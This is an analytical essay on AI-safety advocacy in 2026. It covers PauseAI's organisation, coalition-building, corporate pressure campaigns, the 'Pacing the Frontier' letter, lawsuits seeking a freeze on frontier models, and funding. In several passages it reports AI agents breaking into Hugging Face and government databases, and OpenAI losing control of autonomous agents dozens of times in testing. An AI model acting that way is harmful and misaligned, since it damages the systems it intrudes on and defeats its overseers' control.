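Most people in Britain and the United States want stricter rules on AI, and many say they would accept slower progress to get them. King's College London surveyed the public, students, workers and employers between 16 and 29 April 2026 (*AI and the Future of Work*, 2026). Two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In a Gallup poll of Americans in October 2025, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

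Other polls put support for regulation even higher when they don't mention a cost:

- In Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% of British respondents thought it important that AI be regulated independently, and 84% worried that the government put the technology industry's needs ahead of the public's.
- In *UK Compass*, a 2026 survey of 2,911 British adults, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines.

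None of these answers shows support for PauseAI's treaty. Someone who wants close regulation "even if" it slows development may be picturing a delay of a few months, and may never have considered a halt. Agreeing with a pollster is also easy. A politician needs to know whether voters would put AI above the cost of living or the health service when choosing a candidate, and a question about AI alone can't show that.

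Some groups have claimed that AI would change how people vote. An American poll in March 2026 found that guardrails on AI and protection of copyright were more popular than staying ahead of China in technology. Its sponsor was the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members want AI companies to respect copyright (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign called AI "a vote-moving issue", but it has an interest in politicians believing this, and voters can support a policy without it deciding their vote. The *UK Compass* result is more useful to advocates because it shows that supporters of regulation are more likely to vote than opponents, though they could be voting about something else.

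At a first meeting, an MP's staff told one of the founders of PauseAI Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. This seemed implausible, since polls had shown that about four-fifths of Australians worried about AI's harms and a fifth expected a risk of extinction within twenty years. The founder later concluded that people can be worried without writing to their MP. The chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and sends an experienced volunteer to people's first meetings.

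The main exception is data centres, which people do act on. Gallup found in 2026 that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who would strongly oppose it, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium on data centres after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. Social Change Lab argues that people act because every data centre needs a planning decision and a water permit, and an elected official can refuse it. Residents who object therefore know whom to write to and when, whereas people frightened of superintelligence have to hope for a treaty between the United States and China.

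The entrepreneur's essay contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with a petition of 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing takes much less time than marching. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement has far more signatures than the petition had, but unlike the petitioners, its signatories haven't got what they asked for.

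### The February coalition

In June 2025, Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence that campaigns about AI were still "disparate and localized". The London march in February 2026 was an attempt to unite some of them. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers, which PauseAI UK called a great success for two camps that had historically opposed each other. AI ethics campaigners, who focus on present harms, have often seen talk of extinction as a distraction, while safety campaigners have often found the ethicists' concerns too small.

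The people Transformer's reporter met at the march had come for very different reasons. Three authors and illustrators of picture books were there because AI companies had copied work like theirs. A musician wanted the government to license legitimate uses of AI and forbid the rest. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that was organising protests against data centres the same weekend, supported the march. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence worried about extinction but doubted that current models were anywhere near causing it.

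Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about Anthropic's row with the Pentagon that week, but the people he asked hadn't followed it, so the organisers had evidently reached beyond the usual audience for AI policy. Transformer had also seen research by Social Change Lab, including a trial in which autonomous weapons did the most to make people see AI as a threat, while environmental damage did the most to make them act. Organisers who lead with either issue may therefore lose some of the other's effect.

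Da Rui and Fournes have claimed that newcomers worried about present harms came round to a pause at the assembly that closed the day. The marcher who complained that PauseAI's speaker left out extinction disputes this too. In the marcher's account, people sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries, somebody from each table read out a list, and one person combined the lists. Extinction was on the combined list because some of those present already believed in the risk. Nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. This account is more detailed than Da Rui and Fournes's, and it fits Transformer's description of people discussing their fears in small groups. If it is right, the coalition's members had little influence on its demand and were little influenced by it.

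At PauseAI Australia, about half of the chapter's recruits care much less about extinction than about other harms. A founding director lets people join for their own reasons but keeps the message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When somebody raises data centres, the chapter's volunteers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

This is reasonably honest, since PauseAI publishes its aims and nobody has to join. But a politician who hears that a chapter has a thousand members will assume that they all care about extinction, when perhaps five hundred do. Some potential allies also won't join on these terms. One commenter on the entrepreneur's essay thought the extinction arguments were wrong and that repeating them helped AI companies advertise their products. The commenter would have joined a movement about harms they could already see.

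The essay proposes letting the public choose what to be angry about and leaving experts to turn the pressure into rules that also cover frontier AI. Its main precedent is a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a British teenager, about what Instagram had shown her before her death. The campaign helped produce the Online Safety Act, which went far beyond the original complaint. Incident reporting and independent testing could similarly begin with children's chatbots and extend to the most powerful models. The essay describes this overlap between public concerns and frontier AI safety as its least proven claim. The overlap is plausible for testing and reporting, but much less so for a pause, since nothing parents would want done about chatbots involves stopping a training run.

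### How PauseAI keeps its chapters to one demand

PauseAI began in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Until late 2025 its direction was set by a leadership team of about twenty volunteers and staff, with different people attending different meetings. In December 2025 it began to replace this team with a small paid executive, led by Fournes, that reports to a board that includes Meindertsma. Decisions used to get lost in chat threads but now go into a shared database, under the rule that "if it is not written down, it does not exist". Senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give their views through an advisory council.

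The national chapters belong to a federation. Each adopts the same short set of documents:

- a mission statement and a list of core values;
- PauseAI's public positions, including the pause;
- guidance on messages;
- a code of conduct, which every member signs.

A chapter can add to these documents but can't contradict them, and it decides almost everything else. It uses the name under a brand licence that the centre can revoke. The centre also plans to take ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that it can withdraw those too, but it hadn't finished doing so by mid-2026. Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national chapter, which passes the important ones to the global team's communications director.

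Under this system, members can more easily influence how PauseAI pursues a pause than whether it pursues one. A volunteer who knew about ethical investment once proposed guidelines to steer investors away from companies that add to catastrophic risk. An Australian director took the idea to a meeting of the national chapters. Within minutes, a representative with a background in climate campaigning warned that companies might set up a sham standards body to look responsible, as polluters had done. A purely central organisation or a chapter working alone could have missed this risk.

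The example also bears on a criticism of the whole project. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's article passed on a worry that a movement creates a large "blob" of political will, which more skilful operators then take over. The commenter cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress set up in 1887 to regulate the railways and which arguably ended up protecting them from competition. In the AI version, the biggest companies would form a consortium, win an exemption from the treaty for their own "safety research", and keep racing while the law held back everybody else.

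PauseAI replied that a blob forms when people share a grievance but have no clear demand or organisation, and gave Occupy Wall Street as an example. It relies on a demand that is hard to water down unnoticed, on power split between the centre and the chapters, and on members who expect companies to try to water it down. These safeguards would help if angry newcomers tried to pull a chapter towards some other cause. They wouldn't do much in the commenter's scenario, because companies would be negotiating with governments, which aren't bound by chapter documents. PauseAI could denounce a bad treaty, but its members might struggle to explain to everyone else why the pause they had marched for wasn't a real one.

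The brand licence also gives the centre only limited power over chapters. The centre's main threat is to revoke the licence, which would take away a chapter's name but not its volunteers. When da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money might run out, an Australian director replied that the volunteers there would carry on regardless. That independence helps the movement survive, but it means that losing the licence would hurt a self-sufficient chapter less than a new one.

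### Stop AI and the people who left

The founders of Stop AI left PauseAI over its refusal to allow illegal direct action. Neither side would give up its position, and the split was fairly clean.

Stop AI had a far more serious crisis, which led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025. One of the group's leaders accused Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, of punching him in a dispute about the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared within days, and members raised the alarm because they feared he might attack OpenAI. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

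Stop AI's members rightly put nonviolence ahead of loyalty to a founder and warned the company they had been blockading. Opponents could still use the episode to argue that radical groups breed violence, since it did start in one. Expulsion is also a weak safeguard, because a group loses its influence over someone when it expels them. PauseAI's licences and codes of conduct have the same weakness.

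The people who stayed included Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from Berkeley who went to jail in August 2026. Holdo (2026) writes in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that she had organised the blockade with two other Stop AI activists and said she wanted to "sound the alarm". The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of the older and more respectable organisations, called her trial farcical. He was defending a member of the group that PauseAI's leaders had refused to accommodate.

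### One name, two organisations

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US independently of PauseAI's central organisation, which has no licence to revoke in the US, where its name probably matters most. Da Rui and Fournes pointed out this independence at the top of their appeal for support in mid-2026, and several readers replied that it wasn't good enough.

The sharpest critic accused Elmore of making personal attacks on social media against people who work on AI safety. He said she had attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and had also attacked an Anthropic employee and people at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is broadly on the same side. He had asked both PauseAI organisations to object, and both had refused. He also thought da Rui and Fournes had played down how closely the two organisations worked at the start, and said he would give money to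 neither organisation while they shared a name. He said he still told other people that PauseAI US could be worth supporting if it matched their values.

A PauseAI US staff member defended Elmore, saying the group's priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts, not tweeting. He agreed with Elmore that taking a job at an AI company is morally wrong if you think the company may destroy humanity, and would apply this to sales staff as well as researchers. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts and found much of them appealing, because they thought it useful for somebody to ask whether friends at the labs are complicit. Da Rui left the reply to Fournes, who was on leave.

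This dispute is partly about manners, but it is also about strategy. Many AI safety organisations cooperate with people inside the labs, who supply information and warnings and sometimes defect. Coxon, for example, asked friends in the AI safety community for advice before he went public. If Elmore is right, this cooperation lends respectability to people who are doing something terrible. If she is wrong, attacking lab employees cuts off some of the movement's best sources and discourages others from going public as Coxon did. PauseAI can settle such a question for its chapters through its shared documents, but not for PauseAI US.

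As one reader pointed out, anything good or bad that one PauseAI organization does will reflect on the other, whatever the legal position. The only complete fix would be for one of them to change its name.

### Supporters without a vote

ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute avoid most of these problems because they have staff and supporters but no members who vote on their demands. Supporters sign statements, subscribe to newsletters or email politicians. When ControlAI moved from asking British politicians for binding regulation to promoting a bill that would ban superintelligence, it didn't have to persuade chapters or risk a split.

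This model also seems to attract more people. CeSIA's own survey had found that people agreed on the need to slow down or pause. A commenter from CeSIA was puzzled that they were so reluctant to associate with PauseAI, when the Future of Life Institute had won much more support for a similar demand. The commenter wondered whether research organisations have higher status than campaigning ones, or whether it is a mistake to put the demand in the organisation's name. A simpler explanation is that PauseAI asks more of people, since signing a petition is a small commitment but joining PauseAI means meetings, training and probably a conversation with an MP.

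Fournes called the large lists of signatories and subscribers the visible "top layer", and said PauseAI was building the layer underneath, made up of people who take responsibility for the issue and persuade others they know. He was also quick to say that ControlAI has about ten times PauseAI's budget. Newsletters are unlikely to draw many readers in as deeply as PauseAI drew in one of its volunteers, a software developer who watched a talk from a PauseAI conference online, joined, met other people who shared his fears for the first time in Brussels, and quit his job to volunteer full time.

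PauseAI's members don't control its demand either. They advise, and the executive and the board decide. But they can do more if they disagree. A subscriber to ControlAI can unsubscribe, and a signatory can ask the Future of Life Institute to remove one name out of 71,000. A PauseAI organiser who has spent two years building a chapter can leave with most of its volunteers and start again under another name, as the founders of Stop AI did.

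## What can be won from companies and in court?

Advocates mostly direct briefings and marches at governments, but they also target AI companies. A chief executive can change what a company does without waiting for a parliament, and a company that sells to the public has a reputation to lose. Corporate campaigners therefore use bad publicity, protests and awkward questions from customers and staff to try to make refusing their demands more damaging to the company than agreeing.

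### Lessons from eggs

The model for corporate campaigns comes from animal welfare. Groups such as The Humane League threatened to expose food companies that bought eggs from caged hens, and won many promises to stop. McDonald's promised in 2015 to go cage-free in its American restaurants and finished in early 2024, ahead of its deadline. *Corporate campaigns work*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, urged AI safety groups to copy the method and suggested that AI safety donors pay for experienced animal campaigners to help those groups.

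AI companies may have more to lose than restaurant chains by giving in to campaigners, though. Cage-free eggs cost a restaurant chain a little more, and its rivals can buy them too, so a noisy campaign can easily cost it more than giving in. An AI company that slows down may lose its place in a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Competition could also help campaigners, because losing even a few customers or researchers could hurt a company in a close race. But animal advocates have had most of their success with consumer brands, and AI companies make much of their money from other businesses, which are harder to embarrass.

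AI companies' promises are also much easier to dilute than cage-free egg pledges, which an auditor can check. A company that promises to test its models thoroughly usually chooses the tests, judges the results and decides how much to publish, and it can rewrite the policy the following year.

### Google DeepMind's missing report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It promised to test its models, to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate", and to be open about the process except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

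In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google hadn't answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini. Google published a report about a month after the release. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI accuses the company of breaking its word. The protest PauseAI held outside DeepMind's London office was its biggest at the time.

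PauseAI UK's members also emailed their MPs. On 29 August, in an open letter that TIME saw before publication, 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge. They wanted DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testers, and to publish a timeline for its safety evaluations, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Three more have signed since, and the signatories come from more than ten parties, according to PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025).

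These were modest demands, and a timeline would have been easy to check. It is less clear whether Google had broken its promise, because the pledge set no deadline for publishing and had generous exceptions. A month's silence about the company's best model is hard to call transparent, but a lawyer could argue that the pledge allowed it.

Some people in AI safety also thought PauseAI had chosen the wrong company, since Meta and xAI published far less than Google. PauseAI chose DeepMind because it is the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain, so British politicians had some influence over it, and because companies with a poor reputation for safety have little to lose. Campaigns over broken promises generally work best against companies that have made promises and care what people think, and these are often not the worst offenders.

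There is no sign that Google agreed to a timeline, though several signatories later spoke in PauseAI UK's debate in Parliament.

### Watching the promises

The Midas Project, whose founder Tyler Johnston used to campaign for The Humane League, records changes to companies' safety policies, including changes they don't announce. It also checked which signatories of the Seoul pledges had published the safety policies due by February 2025.

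For example, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 and said that a final version would follow within three months. In May, The Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed. The press picked up the story, and xAI published the policy in August. The publicity may have helped, but xAI could have been working on the policy anyway. Such a watchdog can show that a company is late or has weakened its wording, but it can't make a company promise more. It can also make enemies. OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project in 2025.

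### "We'll stop if they stop"

The hunger strikers of September 2025 asked for much more and got no response. Guido Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Outside DeepMind, Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet made a narrower request, asking its head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Protesters in San Francisco put the same demand to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in 2026.

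The conditional demand asks each company to promise to stop if the others stop. The usual excuse for not stopping is the race between companies, the subject of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A chief executive can't use that excuse to refuse the conditional promise, because it binds nobody until everybody has made it.

A company could also make this promise, win praise for it and never have to keep it, because the condition might never be met. To guard against that, the protesters would need to settle which companies count as major, whether Chinese ones do, and who would check that they had all stopped.

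Companies moved towards this position in 2026. On 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause AI development temporarily, or at least slow it down. Anthropic was worried that AI systems would soon improve themselves without human oversight. Nothing suggests that it was responding to the hunger strikers.

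### Why employees have more leverage

Protesters can put pressure on a company by embarrassing it, and employees can also do so by leaving. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes employees' influence to their bargaining power, because AI specialists are scarce and expensive and managers therefore have good reason not to fall out with them. Hassabis had made the same point, saying that there weren't enough researchers to go around and that they could vote with their feet.

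In 2018 Google employees won a concrete demand in about three months. After news broke in March that the company was working on Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. By June Google had said it wouldn't renew the contract and had published a set of AI principles. But in August employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and two of them complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The principles proved less durable than the decision on Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

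Employees' leverage may be shrinking. Companies depend on researchers because nobody else can do the work, but the leading labs now want AI to do much of it. If they succeed, a threat to resign will matter less just when employees are most worried.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would make a slowdown possible if one became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown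 or make any demands of their employers.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

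The Maven letter had set staff against management over a contract, whereas here some managers signed. Their support gave the request more authority in Washington, but it also suggests that the companies had little to lose from it. The anonymous signatures suggest otherwise, since people rarely hide their names when they agree with their employer.

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws soon asked the companies for more. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, they called on the labs to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing. Four days later Coxon resigned. Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed it.

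The timing suggests that the employees played at most a modest role in this. Altman had already told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development. He was shaken by the Hugging Face break-in, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The letter probably made it easier for chief executives to say the same in public, because it showed that many of their own researchers agreed.

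A voluntary accord with President Trump followed in late September. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), it calls on companies to develop AI safely, set up internal controls, use outside evaluators and meet regularly to agree safety standards. Companies could do all of this without slowing AI development.

### Regulatory capture, or collusion?

Opponents accused the companies of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. In November David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the term to Amodei's plan for compulsory testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had objected in August to the idea that safety required "an extreme concentration of power". The dispute was partly about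 open models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Daily Brief (2026) noted that, a few days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open models.

The charge of capture has some merit. A slowdown that freezes every company at its current level keeps the leaders ahead, and a company with billions of dollars can afford expensive compliance more easily than a startup can. Companies also have an interest in shaping rules they expect to get anyway. But rules on the most capable models would apply first to the companies asking for them, and Meta has its own commercial reasons for opposing them. The employees' letter is a particularly poor example of capture, because it proposes no licence or standard that could keep anyone out of the market. The charge is best judged by the details of each bill,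 especially whether its costs fall on companies well behind the frontier.

The antitrust charge is almost the opposite, that competitors agreed to hold back their own products. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law is usually hostile to rivals who agree to produce less or improve more slowly, even when they have a good reason.

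The companies have a strong defense of their public statements. American law generally protects competitors who ask the government for a rule together, and several executives saying similar things in the same week doesn't prove a deal. "Pacing the Frontier" is safe on this view, because its signatories ask Washington to act. The state lawmakers' request is riskier, because it would have the labs make a pact with each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which suggests Anthropic took the problem seriously, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. A waiver would make a private pact much easier to defend, though the labs wouldn't need a pact if a law applied to everyone.

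### Asking a judge for a freeze

Four nonprofits are among those who have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking it to do what the companies had not.

| Filed | Who sued | Defendants | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
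| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Penalties and a ruling that ChatGPT is a public nuisance; since September, also a ban on new models without outside oversight |
| October 2026 | Eight states, in separate courts | OpenAI | Penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
| 12 November 2026 | Four nonprofits | Five AI companies | A freeze on more capable models |
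| 16 November 2026 | California | OpenAI | Penalties, surrender of profits, and court orders to end the alleged violations |

The nonprofits want an immediate injunction that would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its own best current model. According to Nagle's *Just the Docs*, it would also bar AI systems from autonomously directing AI research. The requested injunction is roughly PauseAI's demand, but made to a court and limited to five companies.

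Their legal claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health, safety or property of a whole community, and breaching state policies on safe frontier AI and on unauthorised access to computers. They cite incidents in which AI agents entered government databases, and use the companies' own warnings as evidence. Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. These statements are relevant because a nuisance claim depends on whether the defendant knowingly helped to create the harm. The strategy has a drawback for safety advocates generally, because if executives' warnings become evidence against them, their lawyers will tell them to stop giving warnings.

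### What stands in the way

The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. In *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* (Evans, 2023), the California Supreme Court decided that an organisation qualifies if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending isn't for the lawsuit. The medical association in that case had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time, which was enough to go to trial. Boston 25 News reported the nonprofits' claim that they had diverted resources in this way, so this requirement looks manageable.

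The harder question is whether the law covers what the companies do. The closest precedent is *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in which environmental groups sued over plastic pollution. The judge let their nuisance claim go ahead but dismissed their unfair competition claim, with permission to amend it. Exxon had no control over the plastic once it was sold, so the court found that it hadn't "permitted" the pollution under the statute the groups relied on. The judge also held that a business practice isn't unfair just because it offends a general policy against some social ill, and that plaintiffs have to tie it to a specific law.

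This is awkward for the four nonprofits, because unfair competition is their only claim. They may have had little choice, since a private plaintiff can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, which is hard to show when the main harm is a future catastrophe.

The nonprofits have better facts than the environmental groups in the Exxon case. OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, whereas Exxon did not drop the litter, and California doesn't let developers argue in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Their argument is weaker when a customer misuses a model, because that looks much more like a consumer littering. The nonprofits also point to specific state policies on AI and computer access. The Exxon ruling came from a federal trial court, so a California judge doesn't have to follow it.

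Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to grant the remedy. The court would need a way to measure whether one model is "more capable" than another, a problem the 2023 pause letter never solved. A freeze at each company's current level would also preserve the companies' current ranking, and it wouldn't bind developers the nonprofits hadn't sued, including all the Chinese ones. The companies will probably argue that such a decision belongs to legislators. OpenAI made that argument against an earlier lawsuit, described by the plaintiff in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, that sought to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until it was proved safe.

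Delay is another danger. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court in July, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported in August that the two sides were still waiting to learn which court would hear it. Florida's September request to stop new models was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but the pause was voluntary and OpenAI could reverse it.

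By early December no court had ruled on the nonprofits' request for a freeze. California's case, filed four days after theirs, has a better chance of winning something. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on the same unfair competition law as the nonprofits, but his case concerns failures to secure and monitor tests that have already gone wrong. A judge could order OpenAI to fix those failures without deciding how capable AI should be allowed to become. States have also won large nuisance cases against technology companies, including a $567 million order that New Mexico obtained against Meta in August, on top of a $375 million penalty.

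Lawsuits can also reveal facts that companies would rather keep private. Florida's case draws on the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public during Musk's trial against Altman. In May, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) used evidence from the same trial to press Bonta to reopen the deal that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. In July, OpenAI had publicly described the Hugging Face break-in and a small number of other cases.

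## Who pays, and what does the money change?

For years, AI safety groups got most of their money for briefings, local chapters and lawsuits from a few very rich people who shared their worries. In 2026 much larger sums arrived, many of them from AI companies and their employees, and a good part of that money went into elections.

### Where the money comes from

The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It makes grants for wealthy donors, mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts its total at about $7 billion, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies that it had given away only about $4 billion by early 2026. The larger figure may include money that donors have committed but Coefficient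 hasn't yet spent. Both figures cover all its causes, including global health and farm animals, so AI safety has received only part of the money.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute is funded largely by cryptocurrency that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021, when it was worth more than $600 million. That donation was large enough that the institute can run its own campaigns and fund other people's without first persuading a grantmaker.

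By November 2026, Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded the Public First network. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, started in June with $5 million from individual tech workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By October, it and its sister non-profit had raised $11.7 million (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

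PauseAI operates on far less. When da Rui and Fournes appealed for funds in mid-2026, it had run for three years in more than fifteen countries on under $600,000. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year. The central organisation could pay for it only until the end of June, and by then the chapter's own appeal had raised about £5,000.

PauseAI expected to run out of money in October, but it kept operating. Its German chapter protested in Berlin on 1 November, and its British chapter led the London march three weeks later. The hundreds of people who applied to volunteer in September may have kept the chapters going. Volunteers do most of the work at a march, so neither event shows how many of PauseAI's paid staff still had jobs.

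### What each legal form allows

How an American group can use a donation depends on its legal form. Two of the three main forms are named after sections of the tax code.

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Can deduct gifts from their taxes; names usually private | Center for AI Safety |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited | Allowed, but not as its main activity | No deduction; names usually private | Public First Action |
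| Super PAC | Rarely, since it exists to influence elections | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates or coordination with them | Must report names | Guardrails Alliance |

Large donors usually need more than one of these forms. Public First Action has three PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). When an advocacy group gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the group as its donor, and the group's own donors can stay anonymous. In April, Anthropic was Public First Action's only publicly known donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Even reporters confuse the forms, as Pigman (2026) did in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* by calling Public First Action a super PAC when Anthropic made its first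 $20 million gift.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition achieves less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's lobbying and policy advertisements, the group can pass more of its other donors' money to its PACs.

The main network on the other side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Obsolete reports that a marketing agency working for Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston also connected Build American AI to two X accounts, one that mocked "doomers" and another that pretended to be a doomer and posted violent messages.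 Leading the Future's supporters often accuse AI safety groups of astroturfing, but these activities look more like astroturfing than anything reporters found behind Jacob Coxon's resignation.

### Why research gets more than pressure

The AI testing group METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. That is more than a hundred times what PauseAI spent in three years. The gap is too large for salaries to explain, although METR does need more money because it has to compete with AI companies for staff, while PauseAI has no competition for the people who hand out its leaflets.

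Part of the explanation is legal. American private foundations, including Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, can't pay for election campaigns or earmark grants for lobbying, so research is the simplest thing for them to support. But they can pay for public education and organising, so these rules can't be the full explanation.

Many people in AI safety also doubt that public pressure is worth funding. According to Da Rui and Fournes, some think public support would make little difference to a decision like this one, while others think it would help but that nobody could build a strong enough movement in time. Funders also have reason to fear the guilt by association that Anton Leicht warned about, since opponents can use a shared grantmaker to tie a testing laboratory to a protest group.

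The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong safety legislation, lost out because of this preference for research. It had drafted a bill that would have required permits for the most dangerous AI systems. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that its usual sort of donor had turned it down and that it would have to close within about a month without new money. The group then closed. In a series of posts around that time, Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He argued that the ratio should be reversed, because research doesn't become law unless someone takes it to Congress. He also thought the grantmakers had too little political experience to judge political work.

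Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a funder could have had better reasons for saying no. The centre was asking for a licensing law when many Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all. A donor who thought the bill had no chance might reasonably have preferred research that would still be useful when the politics changed. About a year later the politics did change, and members of Congress wanted somebody to explain extinction risk to them. By then the centre, which had spent two years getting to know their staff, was no longer operating.

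Donors became much more interested in politics once they had an opponent in Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Public First followed within months to counter it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions on crypto.

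### How election money is supposed to work

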